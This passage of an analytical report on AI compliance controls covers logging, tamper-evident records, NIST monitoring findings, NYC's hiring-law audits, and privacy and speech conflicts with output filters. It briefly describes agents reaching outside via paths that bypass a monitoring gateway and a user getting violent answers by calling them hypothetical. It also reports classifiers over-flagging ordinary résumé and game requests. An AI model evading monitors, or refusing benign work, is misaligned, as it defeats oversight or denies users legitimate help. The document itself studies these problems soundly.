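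## The gap between written policies and working controls

California requires operators of companion chatbots to publish their crisis protocols, but a published protocol doesn't show that the software behind it was running when a user needed it. The fifth premise, that a company can show its control works, depends on evidence that the software was running.

### Design and operating effectiveness

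Auditors assess a control's design and its operation separately. The design is effective if the control would prevent or catch the breach when it runs as described. The control operates effectively if it ran that way throughout a period, such as a year. For example, a shop's consent check could be well designed, looking up the right record and blocking every marketing email without one, but fail in operation because it crashes on 3 March and lets every email through until somebody restarts it on 6 March.

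SOC 2 reports, which many software suppliers commission from auditors to reassure customers, make the same distinction. A Type 1 report covers the design of the supplier's controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how those controls operated over a period, usually several months. Both mostly concern security and the handling of data, so even a clean Type 2 report would not normally show whether a chatbot misleads people about refunds.

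The most obvious failure is a policy that no control enforces. In *AI Governance Is Not Policy. It Is Infrastructure*, Mushahwar and Wagner (2026) describe asking a vendor at a legal technology conference how its product enforced the data-handling policies it advertised. The representative showed them a PDF of an ethics charter and a list of user logins.

Mushahwar and Wagner are lawyers who advise companies on AI governance. Much of the writing that calls policies inadequate comes from firms that sell controls or advice about them, so their examples can illustrate the problem but are poor evidence of how common it is. A standards institute, university researchers and a state auditor, none of whom sell filters, provide better evidence.

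Sometimes a control exists, but someone has switched it off or set it not to apply. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes HubSpot's tool for building business agents, which requires human approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. A company that promises in its handbook that a person approves every action could break that promise with one setting.

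A control may also cover only some channels. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues ran for NIST worried about employees who have an approved AI tool at work but use a personal chatbot account for some questions. The company's filter does not check those conversations.

In other cases the control raises an alert and nobody has decided what should happen next. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". (Unheeded warnings also preceded large trading errors at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022.)

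A careful reader of the design could find most of these failures before they caused harm, but the crash on 3 March would show up only in a record of that week.

### What the logs must contain and how long they last

For most high-risk systems, Article 12 of the AI Act leaves the provider to work out what to log. A company that wants to prove a control worked would need to record at least:

- the proposed action and its time
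- the version of the rule, threshold and classifier then in force
- the facts that the control looked up
- the decision and the reason for it
- any human response, with the person's name and the time
- every start, crash and change of settings in the control itself

C-Trace's audit log already records the decision and the failed condition. The last item matters most for operating effectiveness, because without it an auditor can't tell a week with no violations from a week when the control was off.

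Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers have the same six-month minimum. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Providers and deployers each have to keep only the logs they control. For the shop's ranking tool, the software firm might hold the scores while the shop holds the record of who overruled them.

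Six months is a short retention period for an audit. An auditor who arrives in January to test the whole previous year could find that the shop has lawfully deleted everything from before July. The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" may require a longer period for a hiring tool, since rejected applicants can take a while to complain, but the Act doesn't specify how much longer. Privacy law, meanwhile, is a reason to delete records sooner.

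Two technical standards should eventually establish what counts as a good log. The first, ISO/IEC 24970, is an international standard that European bodies plan to adopt. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue page, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, it defines common capabilities and requirements for logging, and an information model, or agreed structure for the entries. The German standards body DIN lists a final European draft of it on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. The second standard is purely European. Its draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national bodies for comment in May.

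*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that both standards serve Article 12 and that neither was final. The catalogue page, which dates from an earlier stage of drafting, gave June 2027 for the European publication of ISO/IEC 24970. That would leave companies less than six months before the first high-risk duties begin. They can comply with Article 12 without a standard, but they would have to justify their own choice of log fields and would have no presumption of conformity if a regulator disagreed.

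### How a log can reveal tampering

Anyone with the right password can edit an ordinary log file, and a company that has just discovered a breach has a motive to do so.

A tamper-evident log makes later edits detectable. It uses a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. If eᵢ is the i-th entry, the log stores with it

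hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ followed by eᵢ)

Each fingerprint therefore depends on the new entry and, through the previous fingerprint, on everything before it. If an employee changes the refund recorded in the fourth entry from €40 to €400, an auditor who recalculates h₄ will get a different result from the stored one and detect the edit.

This alone doesn't stop an administrator who controls the whole file, because they can change the entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. They could also delete the last fifty entries and leave a shorter log that looks consistent. The usual remedy is to send the newest fingerprint to an outsider, such as the auditor, at regular intervals. If the shop does this every midnight, nobody can rewrite Monday's entries on Tuesday without contradicting the fingerprint the auditor holds. Entries written since the last midnight can still be changed or deleted without detection.

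A variant called a Merkle tree combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one is left. The shop can then prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries by showing only that entry and about 20 fingerprints, so it can answer a question about one customer without disclosing other customers' records.

Article 12 doesn't mention tamper evidence. A provider could comply by keeping its logs in an ordinary file, though a regulator investigating a serious incident would have less reason to trust them.

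### What a log can't prove

Fingerprints protect a log entry only after the software writes it, so if the software labels a marketing email as a service message, the log will preserve the wrong label.

A more serious limit is that a control can log only the events that pass through it. Toyoda and colleagues argue that an agent's actions can reach the outside world by paths that bypass a gateway. An email sent that way leaves no entry in the gateway's log, nor does a question that an employee types into a private chatbot account. A log with 9,640 checks and no breaches is therefore consistent with perfect compliance, but also with a few hundred unlawful emails that bypassed the gateway.

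To find those emails, an auditor needs a second record that doesn't depend on the control, such as the mail server's own count. If the server sent 10,000 marketing emails in March and the consent check approved 9,640, then 360 were sent without a check. Auditors have long compared a company's books with its bank statements for the same reason. The method fails where no second record exists, as with the private chatbot accounts.

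An auditor also has to draw the sample from the mail server rather than the consent check's own log, because the log can't reveal emails that bypassed the check. Even then, a sample of 25 emails without a fault is weak evidence, since it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 11% at 95% confidence.

Brief outages are even harder to find by sampling. If the consent check was down for three days in a year, an auditor who examines 25 random days has only about a 19% chance of picking one of them. The shop could instead have its software test the control every hour by proposing a marketing email to a test address that has no recorded consent. If the control blocks the email, it was working at that moment; otherwise, the software alerts someone. The test results would record any outage longer than an hour, and the blocked emails would be direct evidence of operating effectiveness even on days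 when no real breach occurred.

Hourly tests and logs are strong evidence that a database lookup works, because it treats every email alike. For a classifier, an hourly test shows that the software is running and still catches the test cases. It does not show what share of real breaches the classifier misses, and more logs would not help, because they record each missed breach as a lawful output.

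### The missing standards for monitoring

NIST AI 800-4, the March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, is the broadest independent account cited here of what practitioners find hard about monitoring. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal employees, one for 26 invited outside experts and one for 157 participants from its AI Consortium. The report puts the number of outside experts at about 200, but the attendance figures add up to 183. Including federal employees, they add up to 216, while an appendix gives a total of over 250. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest by following references.

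They sorted the participants' comments and passages from the papers into six categories.

| Category | What it asks | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Does the agent still read order numbers correctly? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Does the chat stay up during a sale? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Do customers understand the answers? |
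| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Do planted instructions get through? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and other rules? | Does every marketing email have consent behind it? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do some groups of customers fare worse overall? |

Compliance and operational monitoring received less attention than the others in both the workshops and the papers. The report lists only two problems specific to compliance: organisations rarely track violations of their own terms of service, and the law is complicated and keeps changing. On the first problem, participants said that people can retrain downloadable models to produce child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations don't monitor for it.

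In their comments on functionality, participants mostly knew what they wanted to measure and asked how, while in their comments on compliance they mostly asked what to look for. This fits the trouble programmers have turning a word like "necessary" into code.

These counts measure what people talked and wrote about, not what companies do. A bank may monitor compliance thoroughly and never mention it at a workshop. The organisers also worked from handwritten or typed notes, not recordings, and the papers stop at June 2025. Still, the participants included model developers, companies that use AI and outside evaluators, and their complaints about standards agree with those in the literature.

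One participant regretted the lack of standards "to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others didn't know which measurements to take, or whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria. When a system runs across many servers, its logs are often left in separate fragments. Without a common standard, an auditor can test whether a control operated as its owner described, but has little basis for deciding whether the description was good enough.

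Money partly explains the gap between written policies and working controls. Participants said that monitoring is expensive, that customers may not pay for it, and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. One asked how anyone can trust companies' internal compliance monitoring.

### What companies publish about their controls

Outsiders can rarely test a company's controls, so researchers have mostly examined what companies disclose. Staufer and colleagues collected 45 facts about each of 30 widely used AI agents, using public documents and correspondence with the developers through the end of 2025. They found no documented guardrails for nine agents. Twelve either gave users no way to monitor usage or only notified them when they reached a limit. Four agents that can run on their own had no documented way for anyone to stop them.

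For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documentation that they disclose by default that they are AI. Business platforms generally left disclosure to their customers. Article 50 of the AI Act didn't yet apply, but the finding suggests how much some providers had to change by August 2026.

Safety frameworks were more common than published safety test results. Half of the agents had documents that referred to a framework, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but 25 had no published results from internal safety tests and 23 had no information about third-party tests. HubSpot reported that a security firm had tried to break into its product but published neither the method nor the results.

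The index can't show that a control is absent, because Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents' behaviour and only four developers sent substantive comments on their entries. A company with excellent filters would look bad if it documented them poorly, and a convincing document would make a company look good even if its filter was broken.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 model developers on 100 yes-or-no criteria about what they disclose. All 13 published which uses they permit and prohibit. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed how well their safety measures worked, and no developer published enough for an outsider to repeat its tests of those measures. On average, developers met 69% of the criteria on acceptable-use policies but 43% of those on monitoring after release.

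The comparison supports the idea that policies are easier to publish than evidence. That support is weaker than it looks, because the questions about monitoring cover topics such as rewards for finding flaws, incident reporting and user feedback, but not whether a company's filter was running.

The average total score also fell, from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the index changed. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions, made others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. The number of companies that submitted their own reports also dropped, from 14 to seven. Some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, but the 17-point drop does not measure how much less they disclosed.

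Surveys that ask companies about their own controls have a similar weakness, because a manager who says a control exists is usually describing its design. There is also no good statistical series to check these answers against. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time does not exist.

### New York City's hiring law

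New York City's Local Law 144 offers a rare chance to compare what a law requires with what employers do. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly audit of the tool for race and gender bias, publish a summary and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

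The roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for instance because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one of them would have to publish an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use of a tool, and outsiders can't see how they weigh its score. The researchers call the result null compliance, meaning that a missing audit could reflect a breach, a lawful exemption or no use of AI at all.

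Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' selection rates, so publishing a bad result would comply with it. But an audit showing a large racial gap could help someone bring a discrimination case, which could be much more expensive than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for a single continuing violation. In nearly all of the published audits, disadvantaged groups were selected at more than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group, a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

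The state's auditors could see more than the students. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the State Comptroller's review of how the city's consumer and worker protection department enforced the law until June 2025. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same 32 companies. If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department missed about 94% of them.

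The department had a formal enforcement workbook for such reviews but, according to the auditors, didn't use it, which in the auditor's terms was a failure of operation. Its complaints system also failed. Of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department, so the small number of complaints was weak evidence of how employers behaved. DLA Piper, a law firm, has an interest in alarming employers, but the figures come from a public auditor. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, which include asking employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

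The Comptroller has also examined how city agencies govern their use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023. It had written definitions, preliminary guidance on generative AI and a process for assessing risk. But the assessments were sometimes voluntary, agencies reported their own tools, and the city still had no complete inventory. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That is progress, but the list may still be incomplete, and the city can't monitor systems that are missing from it.

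### Symbolic compliance

In *Working Law* (2016), a book about US civil rights law, the American sociologist Lauren Edelman offered an explanation of why such gaps last. The law banned employment discrimination without specifying what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating visible structures such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these from company to company until having them came to count as compliance, whether or not they reduced discrimination.

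In the last and most troubling step of her account, courts began to treat the structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, so the employers' own idea of compliance became part of the law. Edelman and her colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred to such structures more often over time. They were most likely to defer when they had to rule without directly observing how the organisation behaved.

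AI regulations use words like "appropriate" and "adequate" that leave open what counts as compliance, and consultants and standards committees are now defining it. A regulator with few engineers may find it easier to check that a company has a risk policy than to test whether its filter works. Under Local Law 144, an employer can meet the audit requirement even if the audit report shows that its tool disadvantages a group.

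But Edelman didn't argue that symbolic structures are always ineffective. A complaints office that begins as a gesture can become effective if its staff have power and take the job seriously. Runtime controls can also be merely symbolic. A log that nobody reads would satisfy much of Article 12, and a dashboard can have as little effect as an ethics charter. A record of cases in which a control changed the outcome, including planted test cases, distinguishes a working control from a symbolic one.

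### The case for documents

Companies that monitor AI outputs at runtime still need their written policies. A log can record that an agent sent an email at 14:02 to a customer with no consent on file, but the company needs a written rule to determine whether that was a breach and who should have responded.

Written documents are useful for assigning responsibility. Mushahwar and Wagner recommend that any company using agents first keep a written register of each agent, the actions it may take and the person accountable for it. Following this advice costs little and brings no revenue to vendors of monitoring software. It would also help with the alert that has no planned response, because the alert would at least have a recipient.

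Documents also fix thresholds in advance. If the shop writes in January that it will suspend the refund tool whenever approvals pass 70%, it can't claim in June, with the figure at 74%, that the limit was 75%. California's SB 53 makes a large developer's published safety framework enforceable against it.

An auditor can test a control only if it has been stated. The state auditors could fault New York's department for ignoring its enforcement workbook only because the workbook existed. If the department had relied on its reviewers' judgement, the auditors could still have disagreed with the results, but they would have had no departmental procedure to compare them with.

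The shop can therefore establish the fifth premise for its consent check. It can state the rule, compare the control's log with the mail server's, deposit fingerprints with an outsider and run hourly tests. For a classifier that judges replies, the shop can use the same methods to prove that the software ran, but it can only estimate how many breaches got through, using test cases that may not resemble future conversations. If the shop rents the whole agent from a supplier, it can prove only as much as the supplier's logs allow, so it has to secure access to them in the contract before anything goes wrong.

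## Conflicts with privacy and freedom of expression

The records that prove a control worked are also records of what people wrote. A control that a company adopts to meet one law can therefore put it in breach of another. The argument that the laws conflict has four steps:

1. A law requires a company to prevent, detect or prove something about its system's outputs.
2. The company can do this only by reading people's messages, storing them or blocking some outputs.
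3. Privacy law limits reading and storing, and the right to free expression limits blocking.
4. No version of the control stays within those limits.

Laws rarely require companies to monitor or control AI outputs explicitly. The AI Act seldom mentions filters, so a company that reads every conversation has often chosen to do so. However, a law in effect requires filters when it leaves companies no other realistic way to comply, as the EU's Court of Justice found for copyright filters.

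Many controls also need little data, which eases the conflict with privacy. The shop's consent check reads one database entry, and a classifier can check a reply without storing any data. However, a control that relies on the event trace has to store the earlier steps.

The rights to privacy and freedom of expression are not absolute. The GDPR lets a company use personal data where the law obliges it to, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows proportionate limits on expression. Most disputes are therefore about whether a narrower control would be enough.

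### What a log may keep

Data minimisation applies to logs as well as to tool calls. The GDPR also allows a company to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose of the processing requires, but it sets no specific time limit.

Suppose a customer asking a shop for a refund mentions that a kettle scalded them and that they take blood thinners. To prove that its consent check worked, the shop needs the customer number, the time, the consent record and the decision, but not the medical details. A classifier that judges replies is harder to audit from these records alone, because a reviewer has to read the text to know whether the classifier was right.

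A company could keep short decision records for a long time, but keep full texts only for flagged outputs and a random sample. In the earlier example of 10 million outputs a day, the 50,945 alerts and a sample of 10,000 make up about 0.6% of the texts. But nearly all of the 50 breaches that the filter misses each day would be among the 99.4% of texts that the company deletes. If the company first kept every text for 30 days, people would have time to complain, but it would have to store 300 million texts.

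A log can also contain the data that a rule protects. If a filter removes another customer's address from a reply and the shop logs the original reply, the log now contains the address. The shop can avoid this by logging only the category of data and the filter's decision.

Erasure requests are also difficult to handle, because the control needs a record of who asked the shop to delete their data. Instead of storing a customer's email address, the shop can store a fingerprint of it made with a secret key. This is safer, but the fingerprint is still personal data because the shop can match it to a person.

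Deleting an entry would also break the chain of fingerprints that makes a log tamper-evident. The shop can solve this by keeping the text outside the chain. For each entry eᵢ it picks a random number rᵢ and calculates

dᵢ = H(rᵢ followed by eᵢ)

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ followed by dᵢ)

It can later delete the entry eᵢ and the random number rᵢ and keep the fingerprint dᵢ. An auditor can still verify the chain, but not what the deleted entry contained. If the fingerprint were computed without the random number, someone could guess the text, for instance by trying every customer's address, and test each guess against the fingerprint.

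Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Even with names removed, the times and details of an agent's actions in an incident report could help an outsider identify the user.

### Promises not to keep data

Many businesses will use an AI model only if its provider promises not to retain their data. The provider can still filter each reply as it passes, but can't look for patterns over several weeks, reconstruct an incident or test a new classifier on old traffic. Rao and colleagues also list privacy commitments to business customers among the things that may stop companies from sharing information.

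A no-retention promise doesn't remove a deployer's own logging duties. If the shop's ranking tool ran on a model with such a contract, the shop or its software supplier would have to keep the logs. Either could do that, but neither would see an attacker try the same trick on ten other shops. The model's provider, which is best placed to notice, has promised not to keep the evidence.

### Aggregate monitoring and its limits

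*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a way for Anthropic to study how people use Claude without staff reading the conversations. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a description of each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that contain private information. "Private" here includes anything that could identify a small group, such as a 15-person business.

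In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final descriptions. Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, which Tamkin and colleagues consider hard to give for free text. At their estimate of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, running Clio on 10 million would cost less than $5,000.

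Clio can find abuse that a filter on single conversations would miss. It found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them.

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. A summary of a large group might show that many users were writing about suicide, but not that one of them was getting worse. Aggregate monitoring therefore suits duties to watch for trends, such as the one in Article 72 of the AI Act, but can't enforce a rule that applies to each output.

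When Anthropic uses Clio for safety enforcement, it also drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. This is hard to avoid, because enforcement requires identifying accounts, but it means that the privacy results for the research version don't carry over to the enforcement version. The enforcement version still excludes certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

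### The ban on general monitoring

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), in the Council of the European Union's text, forbids any general obligation on intermediaries to monitor the information they "transmit or store" or to actively search for illegal activity. An intermediary is a service that carries or stores other people's content, such as a social network. According to recital 30, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Recitals DSA 30*, the law may not impose such a duty indirectly either, though authorities can still order monitoring in a specific case.

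Article 8 limits what governments may demand. It doesn't stop a company from monitoring voluntarily, and under Article 7 a company that does so in good faith keeps its protection from liability for users' content.

The leading case on compulsory filters concerns copyright. A 2019 EU directive made content-sharing platforms liable for users' unlawful uploads unless, among other things, they made "best efforts" to keep out works that rightholders had identified. Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul this rule, arguing that platforms would have to scan everything before publication and would block lawful material.

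The court accepted much of Poland's argument. In the full judgment, reproduced by the case-law site IPPT, it found that large platforms in practice had to use automatic filters, and noted that the EU institutions at the hearing could not suggest an alternative. It held that the legislature was responsible for the resulting limit on expression, even though private companies ran the filters. It repeated an earlier ruling that a filter which "might not distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful content violates freedom of expression.

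Poland still lost because the directive came with safeguards, which the CJEU summarises in *Republic of Poland v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2022). Platforms need only make their best efforts to stop unlawful uploads, but they are required to succeed in not blocking lawful ones, which no real filter can do every time. The court gave no acceptable false positive rate, but it seems to have recognised the problem, since it also relied on users' right to complain and have a person review a wrongful block.

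The court added that platforms can't be required to block content if they would have to assess independently whether it is unlawful. Requiring a filter that compares uploads with a film supplied by its owner is consistent with this limit, but requiring a classifier that decides whether a text is harassment is hard to reconcile with it.

### Text and images that a provider's own model generates

Whether any of this protects a chatbot's outputs is disputed. The main difficulty, as Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo explain in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), is that an intermediary stores information its users provide, whereas a chatbot's user provides only the prompt and the model produces the answer. Intermediaries get lenient treatment because they have no editorial control over what users post, but a company that trains a model and writes its instructions has far more influence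 over the result.

AI Forensics' *Governing AI Search* points out that a platform can take down existing content, while an AI company must prevent or redirect generated content as it is being created. A court looking for a less restrictive alternative to a filter would therefore find fewer options for generated content.

Users write the prompts, and many services store them. Scanning these prompts looks much like the monitoring that Article 8 addresses. The Charter also protects the right to receive information and ideas, and someone who asks a chatbot about abortion law has an interest in receiving the answer whether a person or a model wrote it.

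The distinction between chatbots and intermediaries is already becoming less clear. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The decision is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and does not settle whether the chat function will ever qualify separately. Bassini and Palumbo would apply the DSA or similar rules to generative AI despite the poor fit, giving providers lighter liability in return for duties to manage risks.

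Article 8 probably doesn't cover what a model generates, though it may cover stored prompts. The Charter reasoning in the Polish case should apply to any law that in effect forces a provider to filter, because that reasoning rests on users' rights, not the platform's legal category. It is much weaker against a filter that a company chooses to adopt.

A user whose lawful request is blocked may have little recourse. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services to give users reasons for their restrictions. It also requires online platforms to let users complain, and bars them from deciding complaints by automated means alone. But according to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots From Aiding Violent Attacks*, chatbots can't currently qualify as online platforms because they don't publish content to the public.

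### How lawmakers defended the intimate-image ban

Recital 14 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 describes the ban as a "justified" interference with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, which supports the view that the Charter applies to generated content. In practice, the ban pushes hosted image generators towards using filters.

According to the recital in the Official Journal of the European Union, the ban is proportionate because it protects other people's rights and is "closely tailored", with a rule on intimate images that covers only realistic, non-consensual depictions. A useful comparison is the copyright directive, which was upheld because of its safeguards.

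| Copyright directive | Closest equivalent for the image ban |
|---|---|
| Platforms must not block lawful uploads | None in the recitals |
| Users may quote, criticise and parody | Cartoons, consensual images and medical uses fall outside the ban |
| Rightholders must first identify their works | None; providers must anticipate misuse |
| Platforms need not make independent legal assessments | None; providers must judge realism, identity and consent |
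| Users can complain about wrongful blocks | Notice and action, mainly for reporting misuse |
| The Commission issues guidance | Guidelines, still in draft |

The ban would probably still survive a challenge, because sexual abuse is a much graver harm than copyright infringement and the court didn't say that every filtering law needs the same six safeguards. Few people have a strong interest in making the images that a careful filter would block. However, the recital fails to cover careless filters. Under the AI Act, a provider can be fined up to 7% of turnover if its safeguards are too weak, but it faces no fine if they also block mastectomy photos.

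### Sexual-health advice

A user asks a chatbot whether a rash after sex could be an infection, and a filter for sexual content blocks the answer. The problem is the company's crude filter, not a conflict between laws. The image ban doesn't require the block, because it covers images, video and audio, not written advice. Even for images, recital 12 leaves room for medical uses such as anatomical simulations.

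Anthropic's classifiers have made comparable mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues found that the classifiers often flagged requests for help with résumés, perhaps because personal details are also common in attempts to track someone. The classifiers also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

If the company logs the blocked health question, it harms the user's privacy as well as denying them an answer. The log links the user to a possible infection, and the GDPR protects health data more strictly than most personal data. The company should narrow the filter and, until then, avoid storing the text of blocked health questions with the user's name.

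### A novelist's violent scene

A company's own rules may forbid some lawful fiction, including scenes of a kind common in published novels, such as a character planning and committing a murder. Anthropic's classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group that Clio labelled as requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Tamkin and colleagues measure the classifiers against Anthropic's policy and a model's judgement of how concerning the content is, not against the law, so they treat the unflagged conversations as possible misses.

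A private company may decline to write a lawful scene for a novelist, who can still write it alone or use another service. The threat to freedom of expression becomes serious if a law pushes every service to refuse. The copyright directive dealt with a similar problem by protecting parody and quotation, which suggests an exception for fiction.

But a reader can often recognise a parody from the work itself, whereas only the user's word shows that a chatbot request is for a novel. The Tumbler Ridge shooter reportedly got answers by calling violence hypothetical. A better rule would depend on what the output contains. It would allow a frightening murder scene without usable instructions, whoever asked for it, and block a working bomb recipe even if a character reads it aloud. This leaves hard cases, such as realistic surveillance techniques in a thriller, but the company wouldn't have to investigate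 whether its users are novelists.

### A user in crisis and the police

The hardest case is when a company passes the messages of a user in crisis to the police. In 2025, OpenAI announced that it might refer imminent threats against others to the police, and Al-Sibai describes in Futurism how this angered people concerned about privacy. After Tumbler Ridge, the company was criticized for reporting too little, and it lowered its threshold for referrals.

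Article 18 of the EU's DSA requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information raising a suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This duty would apply to a chatbot provider if a chatbot that stores conversations counts as a hosting service. Suspicion is a considerably lower threshold than the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI looked for in June 2025. However, Article 18 doesn't require the company to search for such information, so a company that reads fewer conversations will have less to report.

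Article 18 doesn't apply to users who threaten only themselves, because suicidal thoughts are not a crime. OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) allows disclosure in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury to "a person", which could include the user. Disclosure may save a life, but it may also bring armed officers to the home of someone who wanted to talk, and people who expect that may stop writing about how they feel.

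Human review intrudes on users' privacy even when the company contacts nobody about what it finds. With the filter in the worked example, reviewers would read about 53 lawful outputs for every real breach. This intrusion is easier to justify for catching threats to life than for catching rude replies, and it would be easier still to justify if reviewers saw only the messages they needed.

The safeguards from the copyright case don't work as well here, because a police visit can't be undone the way a wrongly blocked video can be restored after a complaint. A trained person should therefore read the surrounding conversation before any referral. If the only danger is to the user, the company should offer a crisis service first, and call the police only if death seems imminent and nobody else can reach the user in time.

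## Whether required controls reduce the harm the rules aim at

Controls that read private messages and block lawful replies are easier to justify if they protect people from something worse. An audit can show that a control ran as designed, but not that it protected anyone, because the harm can continue by another route even when the control works perfectly.

### Outputs blocked, rules followed and harm reduced

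A company can count the outputs its control has blocked, check whether it complied with the rule, or measure how much the harm that the rule targets has fallen. Reducing that harm is the regulatory goal, which is distinct from the conduct the rule requires.

| Measure | Marketing emails | Fake intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs blocked | Emails that the consent check stopped | Requests and images that the filter stopped |
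| Compliance | Whether every email sent had consent behind it | Whether the safeguards were adequate |
| Harm reduced | How many fewer unwanted emails customers get | How many fewer people become victims |

Compliance can improve while the harm the rules aim to reduce gets worse. Suppose a shop adds a checkout consent box that hardly anyone reads, and the number of marketing emails blocked by its consent check falls from 400 in the month before to 20 in the month after. Every email sent complies, but customers get 3,000 more emails that they never wanted.

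US criminals steal paper cheques from the post and sell photos of them on the messaging service Telegram. Recorded Future, a company that sells threat intelligence, reports in its *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* that the number of these images fell by 42% in 2025, mostly because Telegram acted against channels that broke its rules. But only the number of duplicates fell, while the number of different cheques on sale rose by 3%, to 233,000. The fall in images therefore did not mean that the trade in stolen cheques had shrunk by a similar amount.

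### What blocked users do next

When an image generator refuses a request, the user can give up, reword it, open another account, switch to a competitor, or download a model and delete its filter. Displacement occurs when a control moves harm elsewhere instead of preventing it.

Let A be the number of harmful outputs that a service would produce without a control, b the share that the control blocks, and d the share of blocked outputs that users then obtain some other way. Then

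harm prevented = A × b × (1 − d)

Suppose users make 10,000 attempts to get harmful outputs, a control blocks 99% of them, and users get 60% of the blocked outputs elsewhere. The control prevents 3,960 harmful outputs, though the company can truthfully report that it blocked 9,900. The company can't measure the 60% from its own logs. If users move to a competitor, the evidence is in the competitor's logs, and if they run a model on their own computers, there may be no logs at all.

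The number of blocked outputs can also understate a control's effect, because it falls if people learn that the filter works and stop trying. Retries inflate the number, since one person who rewords a request 50 times adds 50 blocks while threatening a single victim.

Blocking misuse on one service rarely pushes all of it elsewhere, because effort puts people off. Grok's users needed only a photo and a few words, while running a downloaded model takes suitable hardware and some skill. A good filter on the easiest service could therefore prevent a lot of casual misuse. But when people do switch to a downloaded model, nobody can suspend their accounts or act on a victim's report.

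All of this assumes that somebody wants the forbidden output. If a filter stops the shop's agent from disclosing a customer's address by mistake, nobody will try to get the address from another shop, whereas someone whose attempt at misuse is blocked may try elsewhere. Blocked mistakes are therefore much better evidence of prevented harm than blocked misuse. Trading controls mostly guard against mistakes and card-payment controls against thieves, so the former are more relevant to AI duties meant to prevent errors and the latter to duties meant to prevent misuse.

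### The US market access rule

Since 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required live controls at US brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through them. Under Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, these controls must be "reasonably designed" to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders of an inappropriate price or size, and apparent duplicates (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. The AI Act, by contrast, leaves most companies to decide whether they need a filter.

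The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the regulatory goal as protecting the broker's own finances, other market participants, the integrity of trading and the stability of the financial system, which is a broader goal than stopping bad orders.

### Knight Capital's missing check

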